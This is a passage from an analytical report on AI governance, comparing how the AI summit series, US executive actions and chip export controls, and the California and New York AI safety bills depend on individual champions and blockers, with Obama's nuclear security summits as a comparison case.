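The network of institutes grew out of a statement of intent in Seoul. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and their staff have since run joint tests of AI models. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Technical cooperation had thus continued through changes of government in both the United States and Britain.

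But membership in the network does not give an institute the right to see companies' models. Britain and the United States both belonged to it in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute.

The report and the network now rely more on the British institute, which Sunak also founded, than on Sunak himself or the summits. A prime minister who closed the institute would damage both the report and the network.

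### Why Obama wanted leaders in the room

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Obama promised to hold a summit on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. The most important materials are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (uranium concentrated enough to use in a bomb). Making either takes a large industrial plant, so a terrorist group would have to steal it.

Laura Holgate, the White House official who led the American preparations, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that presidents and prime ministers were invited because experts already knew how to secure the material, but governments lacked the political will to take hard and often expensive decisions. A head of government can decide to give up a research reactor's fuel, which the reactor's director usually can't do. Holgate also acknowledges that her team relied on Obama's "star power" to attract leaders who were not especially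 worried about nuclear terrorism.

Her team invited about 50 countries, which together held more than 98% of the material, and kept the summits outside the United Nations to avoid its negotiating rules. Each leader was supposed to bring a specific national pledge, called a "house gift". American embassies often spent months beforehand encouraging a government to make one, or offering technical help. Groups of countries could also make joint pledges, called "gift baskets", without waiting for everyone to agree. Two years later the leaders met again and reported what they had done. According to *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy*, the prospect of that meeting made states accountable for their promises.

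*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 commitments that countries had made by the fourth summit. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and shipped out the last of it in March 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. Japan and the United States announced in 2016 that they had removed more than 500 kilograms of weapons-usable material from Japan, according to *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016).

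Estimates of how many countries got rid of all their material during these years vary. Kutchesfahani and colleagues say at least eight summit participants did, and Malin and Roth say eighteen countries. In *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, Neakrase (2026) counts fifteen countries that eliminated their civilian stocks. The estimates may differ partly because some include countries outside the summits.

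The summits don't account for the whole decline, though. More than 50 countries once had such material and only 22 had it by 2018, a drop of at least 28. Even on the highest count, ten or more of those countries must have given it up at other times, mostly before Obama took office. The United States had been paying for removals since the 1990s, and George W. Bush had also led international work on nuclear security, as BASIC's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit returns to Washington* (2016) points out. Some of the removals after 2010 would surely have happened without the summits, perhaps later. But it's hard to picture an ordinary president getting some 50 governments to send their leaders to four summits.

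### Ending the series on purpose

The leaders agreed that the 2016 summit in Washington would be the last. In an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report, Holgate attributes the decision to "summit fatigue". Obama had nine months left in office, and Russia, which has one of the two largest stocks of nuclear material, did not attend. The summits had not met Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama’s last Nuclear Security Summit* (2016).

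Unlike many champions, Obama planned for the handover. The leaders approved action plans for five permanent bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations, Interpol and two coalitions of governments that work against nuclear terrorism or the spread of weapons. They also set up a contact group so that senior officials would keep meeting. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, said the leaders were passing the baton to international organisations, and that all of them would be ready to return if necessary (Superville and Lederman, in *World leaders urge action against terrorism at nuclear security summit*).

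Specialists had doubts immediately. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016), the action plans offered few steps beyond what the five bodies were already doing. Four years later, Roth and Bunn concluded in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* that these bodies had not taken over any substantial part of the summits' role. Yearly spending by the IAEA's nuclear security division had fallen from €38 million at the end of the summits to €24 million in 2018–19. Interpol did better, partly because its staff had helped to write their own plan and used it to guide later work.

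Part of the trouble was that Obama had invited only some 50 countries to the nuclear security summits. The small group could move quickly, but it had no authority over the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has about 170 members. Some governments that had not been invited objected to letting the summits shape the agency's programme. The IAEA has mostly avoided mentioning the summits.

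Attention to nuclear security kept falling. Neakrase reports that the contact group went dormant during the pandemic and that the IAEA's 2024 ministerial conference on nuclear security was the first that failed to agree on a declaration. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The 2023 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2023) found for the first time that security was regressing among countries with weapons-usable material.

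Neakrase counts only two countries that have eliminated their material since 2016. Fewer countries were left to do so. Of the 22 countries that still have such material, nine have nuclear weapons and won't give it up, which leaves about 13. Including the countries that have already finished, roughly 15 of 30 plausible candidates eliminated their material during six years of summits, and two of the remaining 15 did so in the following decade. The remaining cases are also harder, because the summits dealt with the easy ones first. Malin and Roth, for example, expected political obstacles in Belarus and South Africa.

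### Obama's exit or the end of the summits?

Obama left office within a year of the last summit, relations with Russia were already bad, and a pandemic and a war followed. Any of these could explain the slowdown. An IAEA ministerial conference in December 2016, held while Obama was still president, helps to separate these explanations. His officials hoped countries would bring new pledges to it, as they had to the summits. They lobbied for months and largely failed. Roth and Bunn describe a string of five-minute statements, no real discussion, and a declaration weaker than the one from 2013.

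Obama was still president during that conference, and Holgate says that the countries arguing in Vienna were essentially the ones that had been most active at the summits. The difference was that their leaders no longer attended. This is fairly good evidence that the summit format mattered independently of Obama, although Trump had won the election a month earlier and other governments may already have been discounting American promises. So keeping Obama in office would probably not have been enough unless he had also continued the summits.

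Some nuclear security work continued without leaders. An amendment extending the main treaty on protecting nuclear material to storage and use inside a country had been waiting for ratifications since 2005. It entered into force in May 2016, after a surge of ratifications during the summit years, and 20 more countries had joined by the end of 2019. Its members agreed on a substantive outcome at their review conference in 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and will meet again in 2027. Several joint pledges also remain active, with Norway leading on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium, Britain on transport, and Belgium and the United States on threats from insiders. Most of the other pledges have stagnated. Governments took charge of each active pledge, so they may be acting as smaller champions.

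### Completed work and a change of subject

Obama's nuclear security summits formally ended, but much of what they achieved cannot be undone by a successor. Uranium removed from a country stays out even if a new president loses interest in the issue. These removals are an extreme case of Lowande and Poznansky's finding that orders to move property tend to survive. The AI summits continue, but they have completed much less that a later government or company could not reverse.

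Obama's summits had an easier task, so it would be unfair to attribute the difference to his better planning. His guests knew what they had to do and lacked only the will. AI developers don't yet know how to make a model reliably do what they intend, as the British institute told Burnham in November 2026, so a leader at an AI summit can't simply promise to do it by the next one. AI also has no close equivalent to a stock of uranium that can be shipped away, because developers can copy model weights (the numbers from training that make up the working model) and knowledge of how to train a model spreads.

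Still, the organisers of an AI summit could ask for more work that someone can finish and others can check. The Seoul commitments came close, since each company was due to produce a specific document by a specific meeting. Governments might promise to pass a reporting law, fund a testing laboratory or complete a security inspection of their companies' data centres before they next met. A champion who expects only two or three years in office would do well to collect such pledges early and worry less about the wording of a declaration.

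### Do rotating hosts make a series last?

A defender of the AI series could argue that rotating hosts protects it, because no single election can end the series and every host acquires a stake in it. This has worked so far. The series continued after both Sunak and Yoon left office, Switzerland volunteered to host a year before the Delhi summit took place, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028 (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026)). Hosting is also cheap. The main event in Geneva should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

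The nuclear summits also rotated, from Washington to Seoul to The Hague and back to Washington, but they still ended. South Korea and the Netherlands kept to Obama's subject, with some additions, and Holgate's team worked on all four summits. Rotation seems to have mattered less than who controlled the agenda and whether anyone still wanted to host. Countries want to host AI summits because they expect investment and prestige, while hosting a nuclear security summit mostly brings expense and difficult questions about how nuclear sites are guarded. Two summit series on such different subjects are not enough to isolate the effect of rotation.

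A better argument for keeping a series alive is that a later host can change its subject back, which looks easier than restarting a series from nothing. Rutte said the nuclear summit leaders would return if needed, but nobody has reconvened them in ten years, even after Russia occupied a Ukrainian nuclear power station and attacks damaged nuclear facilities in Iran. The AI summits at least have a date, a venue and a list of people to invite. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador working on the Geneva summit, says his government will build on the outcomes of all four earlier meetings (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*), so Geneva could return to Bletchley's.

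The value of the summit series depends on whether leaders who care about safety use it, and in November 2026 two of them acted outside it. Burnham chose the G20 for his Manchester Compact. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to hold countries to that deadline.

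## Presidents, advisers and US executive action on AI

Burnham's compact and the Geneva summit both need American support, and the American position on AI depends mostly on the president and a few advisers. Congress has passed little on the subject, so presidents have relied on executive orders, agency rules and small offices, all of which a successor can change. When Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, the party in power and almost all the senior advisers changed at the same time. Several of Trump's advisers have since left while he and his party stayed in power, which makes it easier to see what individual advisers contribute.

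### Who drove Biden's policy

Biden took a personal interest in AI during 2023. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, led the White House's work on Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October. Reed told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and that the film had added to the president's worries. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, said Biden had told staff not to work at the normal pace of government.

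Ben Buchanan, an academic who became the White House's special adviser on AI, helped write the order and a 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, set up the US AI Safety Institute inside her department, which also writes the rules on chip exports.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, changed the purpose of US export controls on chips. Earlier policy had aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chip technology. In a speech in September 2022, Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Sullivan's staff, worked to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of that equipment,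 to adopt similar limits.

The order probably didn't depend much on any one of these advisers. White House scientists had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" a year earlier, Vice-President Kamala Harris was working on AI policy, and ChatGPT had made the issue urgent. If Reed had held another job, somebody else would have run the process, though perhaps more slowly.

The chip controls are better evidence of personal influence. They came out almost two months before ChatGPT, when few voters were asking for them, so public alarm about chatbots can't explain them. Sullivan and Chhabra restricted China as a whole, while a different national security adviser might have kept restricting one company at a time, as Trump's first administration did when it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips.

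### What outlasted the order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. Its strictest part used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government about any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have made the reports a regular requirement, but never finished it.

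The change of party explains the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI better than his departure does. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. If Harris had won that November, Biden and many of his advisers would still have left, but the order would very likely have stayed. The repeal was quick because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress. Repealing a statute would normally have taken 60 votes in the Senate, which Republicans didn't have, although they had won both houses.

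The revocation did not undo work that agencies had already completed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published guidance on the risks of generative AI in July 2024, and companies could keep using it. But many of the more than 200 AI specialists whom agencies had hired under the order were still on probation in early 2025, when the new administration dismissed probationary staff across the government.

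The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free computing power, also survived. The National Science Foundation had started a pilot under Biden's order, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported continuing it. Policy feedback theory predicts this, because universities and the companies that donate computing power had come to value the pilot. But Congress had ordered planning for such a resource in January 2021, so it was never purely Biden's project, and its survival only modestly supports the theory.

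Trump kept more of Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI than of the order that produced them. The White House budget office issued those rules in March 2024 and replaced them in April 2025. The new version still requires each large agency to have a chief AI officer, publish a list of its uses of AI, and test and assess the riskiest ones. Biden's rules had separate categories for uses that threatened people's rights and uses that threatened their safety, which Trump's rules merged into one "high-impact" category.

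The way these rules were set up probably explains most of this continuity. A law that Trump signed in 2020 requires the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and keep it up to date, so officials could rewrite the rules but not drop them. In December 2020 Trump also ordered agencies to list their uses of AI. Biden built on that order, so either party could continue the practice without crediting the other.

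Trump also kept some of Biden's policies but reissued them under his own name. In his last week in office, Biden signed an order to open federal land to AI data centres. Trump left it in force for six months, then replaced it with his own order, which had much the same aim. Anyone counting revoked orders as failures would include this one, although the policy continued.

### An institute with three names

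Raimondo announced the American AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit. Like Britain's, it began without a statute and depended on voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release. That October, more than 60 companies, universities and campaign groups asked Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year, but Congress did not. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025.

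In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its testing agreements, concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons, and took on examining Chinese models. Britain's Labour government had made a similar turn towards security four months earlier, so Republican ideology can't fully explain the American one, although Lutnick's hostility to regulation certainly fit that ideology.

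The centre then had three heads in about three months. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and an official said his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the centre's acting head. In May, the Commerce Department had deleted a web page about testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI without saying why.

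By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. Its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", had ordered the executive branch to use the term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that this will let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

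The centre still exists but performs only part of its former role. Companies still bring it models to test, but the public no longer learns what it finds. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The British and American institutes are a fairly natural comparison, since both began in the same week without a statute and both have passed from one party to the other. Britain's had a prime minister who had promised to strengthen it, and several of its early leaders still work on AI in government. The American institute passed to a president who had promised to repeal the order that gave it many of its tasks, and its first director left within weeks. It seems to have lasted because other organisations found it useful, including AI companies such as OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. But no senior official has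 consistently championed it, which may be why it has not grown. It is unclear from the evidence whether Trump's officials kept it because it was useful or because closing a $10 million office was not worth the trouble.

### Chip controls and Trump's exceptions

Biden's last major chip measure was the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Trump was touring the Gulf that week and announced deals to supply its governments with large numbers of American chips. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had helped arrange the deals.

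The rule came out in Biden's last full week, so nobody had built a business around it and few people stood to lose from its withdrawal. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, had opposed the rule from the start, and several Republican senators had asked the department to withdraw it. Another Republican president would probably have withdrawn or weakened it too. Trump's personal influence is clearer in what replaced it, because he prefers to bargain with one country at a time.

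The older controls on China had wider support, and their history since 2025 is more complicated. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay just within Biden's limits. Three months later the administration quietly reversed this decision (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump a few days earlier. In August Trump agreed to let the sales go ahead if the government received 15% of the revenue. He told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated a lower share.

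In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut of the sales. A Commerce Department rule followed in January. Officials had previously refused such licences by default, but would now consider each application on its merits if it met extra security conditions.

By 11 May 2026, the department had approved the export of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000. All four are on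 the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

A president can grant an exception to an export control, but sales also depend on whether companies and the Chinese government want to use it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them although it still had US permission (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

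Sullivan and Chhabra's central policy, a ban on selling the most advanced US AI chips to China, has outlasted both men's time in government and a change of party in the White House. It was still in force in November 2026. Support from both parties is the best explanation, since many Republicans in Congress think the controls are too weak. The policy had little legal protection, because the main export control law, passed in 2018, leaves most decisions to the executive branch. Trump could therefore make large exceptions without a congressional vote.

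The exceptions look like Trump's own work. He personally announced the H200 decision, bargained over the government's share and went against much of his own party in Congress. But Sacks had also argued for selling chips, saying it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. It's hard to know whether Trump would have reached the same decision if his advisers had opposed it.

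David Feith, who held the equivalent of Chhabra's old job and favoured strict controls, might have opposed reversing the H20 restriction, but he lost his post at the start of April 2025. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, followed in May, and the White House then cut the National Security Council's staff heavily. The government reversed the restriction in July. That sequence fits champion dependence only in part, because the government had imposed the restriction just after Feith left and so evidently didn't need him to do it. His absence may still have made the restriction easier to reverse.

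### One president, changing advisers

Trump began his second term with a small group of AI advisers. He created the post of AI and crypto "czar" for Sacks, a venture capitalist, and also chose him to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) (McKenzie, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*, 2024). The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, says in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Sacks had extensive investments in AI and steered policy to benefit the industry.

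Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer in Trump's first term, became director of the White House science office. Congress created that office in 1976 and the Senate confirms its director, so his position was more secure than Sacks's. Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist, worked on AI policy with both of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined the science office in April 2025 and was one of the main drafters of the AI Action Plan. In the plan, the administration promised to remove regulations and speed up data centre construction, but it also gave the testing centre new work.

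All of them except Kratsios had left their posts by July 2026, and policy sometimes changed soon afterwards.

| Who left, and when | What happened to policy | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Feith, April 2025 | The administration halted H20 sales, then allowed them in July | Huang lobbied Trump directly |
| Dean Ball, August 2025 | The Action Plan stayed in place | He had finished writing it |
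| Sacks (as czar), March 2026 | By May the White House had a draft order on testing models | A new model alarmed officials in April |
| Burns, April 2026 | Testing continued, but a page about it disappeared in May | He had been in charge for only four days |
| Krishnan, end of June 2026 | In August the administration finished its framework for sharing new models | Trump had ordered the framework before Krishnan left |
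| Fall, July 2026 | The centre was no longer publishing its reports | It may have stopped before he left |

The simplest case is Dean Ball, who left a few weeks after the plan came out. The administration kept following it, so the plan didn't depend on him by then. He still had influence after leaving. He and the law professor Kevin Frazier later proposed a short period for the government to examine a model before its release, and a similar idea appeared in the White House's draft order of May 2026.

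Krishnan had also shaped the Action Plan, and he left to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). When Reuters reported his departure in *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), Trump was considering whether the government should buy stakes in AI companies. Policy had moved away from the plan's hands-off approach while Krishnan was still an adviser.

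The directors of the testing centre mattered less than the officials above them, who made the decisions that affected it most, such as its funding, its name and whom it reports to. Neither Burns nor Fall stayed long enough to become a champion. The high turnover was still harmful, because companies and other agencies could not tell who would be in charge in a few months. It also reflected a wider dispute, as Burns lost the job because the administration was quarrelling with his former employer.

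### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

On 21 May 2026, the heads of several AI companies were due in the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the companies' executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that Sacks, who had stopped being AI czar two months earlier, telephoned the president that morning without telling anybody and "derailed it".

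The order was mild and mostly directed the government to improve its own cyber defences. Developers could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that officials and trusted companies could find and fix the weaknesses those models exposed. The order expressly ruled out any compulsory licence. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing anyway and let China catch up.

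Semafor reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order and had sympathisers on the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office, while OpenAI supported it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gives Zuckerberg a key role alongside Sacks. One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources says the president simply hates regulation, so he may not have needed much persuading. With so many other opponents, the order might well have stalled even if Sacks had been unavailable that morning.

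Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides had convinced him that the administration couldn't put off the subject indefinitely. The revised order cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with more than this. Its source says he secured the shorter testing period, kept the scheme voluntary and limited it to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, pushed for the sentence against licensing. But the scheme in the cancelled draft was already voluntary, and the draft contained the licensing sentence word for word. Either Sacks had won those points before 21 May or this account overstates his role. With help from others, his call visibly delayed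 the order by twelve days and cut 60 days from the testing period.

Those 60 days could matter. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the testing centre had the resources to review every model even in 90 days, citing a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. A drawback of the longer period was that, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), it wasn't clear whether companies that gave Washington early access could still show the same model to allied governments. The White House's September request to withhold models from the British institute raised the same problem.

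Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was the champion on the other side. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe him as part of a group that took the risks of advanced models seriously and wanted the order signed. The draft put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, an odd job for a finance ministry when the government already has a cybersecurity agency. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's influence may explain the choice. If so, a later treasury secretary may not want the clearinghouse, and the department has no other obvious reason to run it.

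Later measures have mostly been voluntary too. In August an official said that the administration had finished the framework for companies to share previews of powerful models (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). A more ambitious draft order to set up a self-regulatory body for the leading AI companies stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In late September Trump and company leaders signed an accord that promises internal and external reviews of AI (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). By November his administration had not said how it would check that the companies complied.

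On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three others. He had not said what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). Since it rests on the president's authority and its name uses his favourite phrase, a successor of either party could drop it easily.

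The government has also acted forcefully without any settled procedure. The June order explicitly did not require approval of new models, but that same month the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, from the market. The department lifted the directive by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans, according to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). The order had given Anthropic little indication of this risk. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned a few weeks earlier that without stable rules, officials would set terms case by case.

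### When a blocker leaves

A blocker is the opposite of a champion, someone who uses influence to stop or reverse a measure, as Sacks did in May. The same counterfactual test applies, except that a blocker lowers a measure's chances. If a measure has a 20% chance of succeeding with the blocker in the job and a 50% chance with an ordinary person in the same job, the blocker's departure raises its chance by 30 percentage points. The departure makes no difference if nobody else wants the measure.

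Sacks's exit seems at first to fit this well. He stepped down as czar in late March 2026, and within two months the White House had its first serious plan for testing models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the eventual order as a sharp change of direction. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), it unsettled technology companies that had backed Trump for his hands-off approach, and some people in the industry began to miss Biden's style of regulation.

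But in April, between Sacks's exit and the draft order, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find serious flaws in software. Bessent's large role in AI policy dates from then. The model might have led to the draft order even if Sacks had stayed, and his departure might have changed little without the model, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each mattered. The phone call in May is better evidence that Sacks was an obstacle, but it also shows that he still had influence after leaving.

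Sacks kept his influence after his job as White House AI and crypto czar ended. He had used up the 130 days that the law allows a special government employee to serve, according to Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026), but he stayed on as co-chair of PCAST. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that nearly all of the first members Trump named to the council that month were current or former chief executives of large technology companies. An analyst could have predicted almost to the month when Sacks's job as czar would end and still have been wrong about what would change. For an adviser, it is more useful to know whether they still have access to the president than when their appointment ends.

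The most important blocker may be Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. By some accounts, he disliked the May order even before Sacks called him, yet he signed nearly the same text twelve days later. He had also reversed the halt on H20 sales after three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that policy depends on whoever spoke to him last. If they are right, advisers can strongly influence when he acts and details such as the 30 days, but none can count on a decision lasting.

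Jensen Huang held no government job, but he was probably the most effective opponent of tighter chip controls. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their users, and imposes extra licensing on chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

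The goal of controlling remote access to AI technology was revived at almost the same time as Huang, who had blocked it, was removed. But the scandal that removed him also drew attention to this gap in the controls, because Megaspeed sold remote access to Chinese companies. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing that loophole. The timing is therefore a much weaker test of Huang's influence than a quiet retirement would have been. A proposal was also already available, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

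Huang's departure has not revived the larger goal of keeping powerful older chips out of China. Four days after the new rule, Bessent said the proper restrictions were in place and the H200 needed no more. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which would take part of that decision away from the president and his advisers.

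## AI and climate laws and the legislators who drove them

Any of those bills on chip licences would bind later presidents as well as Trump if Congress passed it. Congress has not passed a broad AI law, but California, New York and the European Union have. Most of the politicians who drove those three laws have left the institutions that passed them or will leave within weeks. The laws are too new to show much about how such laws fare after their champions leave, but two older British statutes, on climate change and foreign aid, have a longer record.

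### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ calculations in training. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to switch off any model they directly controlled.

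Wiener had to compromise before the bill left the legislature. An early version would have created a new state department to enforce the rules, but legislators reduced it to a supervisory board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, an unusual intervention in a state bill. The legislature passed it anyway in August.

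Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also noted near the start of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was probably thinking about the industry too. A two-thirds vote in both chambers could have overridden him, but California's legislators had not overridden any governor for more than forty years, so in practice his decision was final.

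It is less clear that the decision depended on who was governor. Any Democratic governor would have heard from the same companies and members of Congress, though one with no national ambitions might have cared less about them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In the veto message, Newsom announced a working group of AI experts. In a statement on his website, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to engaging with the group. A few months later he introduced SB 53, which at first contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements, and Wiener added them to his bill in July (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

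| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Switching models off | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
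| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest fines | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 places its most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill lost some of its content between July and September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill dropped safety and liability provisions after technology industry lobbying. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), reports that late amendments also limited whistleblower protection to a smaller group of employees.

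Newsom's veto removed the liability, the audits and the switch, and his working group supplied most of what replaced them. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Wiener thanked him for both the group and the signature. The text of the bill supports giving Newsom this credit, though Wiener also had good reason to be polite to a governor whose signature he needed.

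Wiener's contribution is clearest after the veto. Many sponsors would have moved on to a subject with better prospects, and no other Californian legislator had worked as long on catastrophic risk. Without him, California would probably still have passed some AI laws in 2025, because several of his colleagues were writing them, but it seems less likely that any of those laws would have required the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe.

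### New York's version

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former software engineer, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

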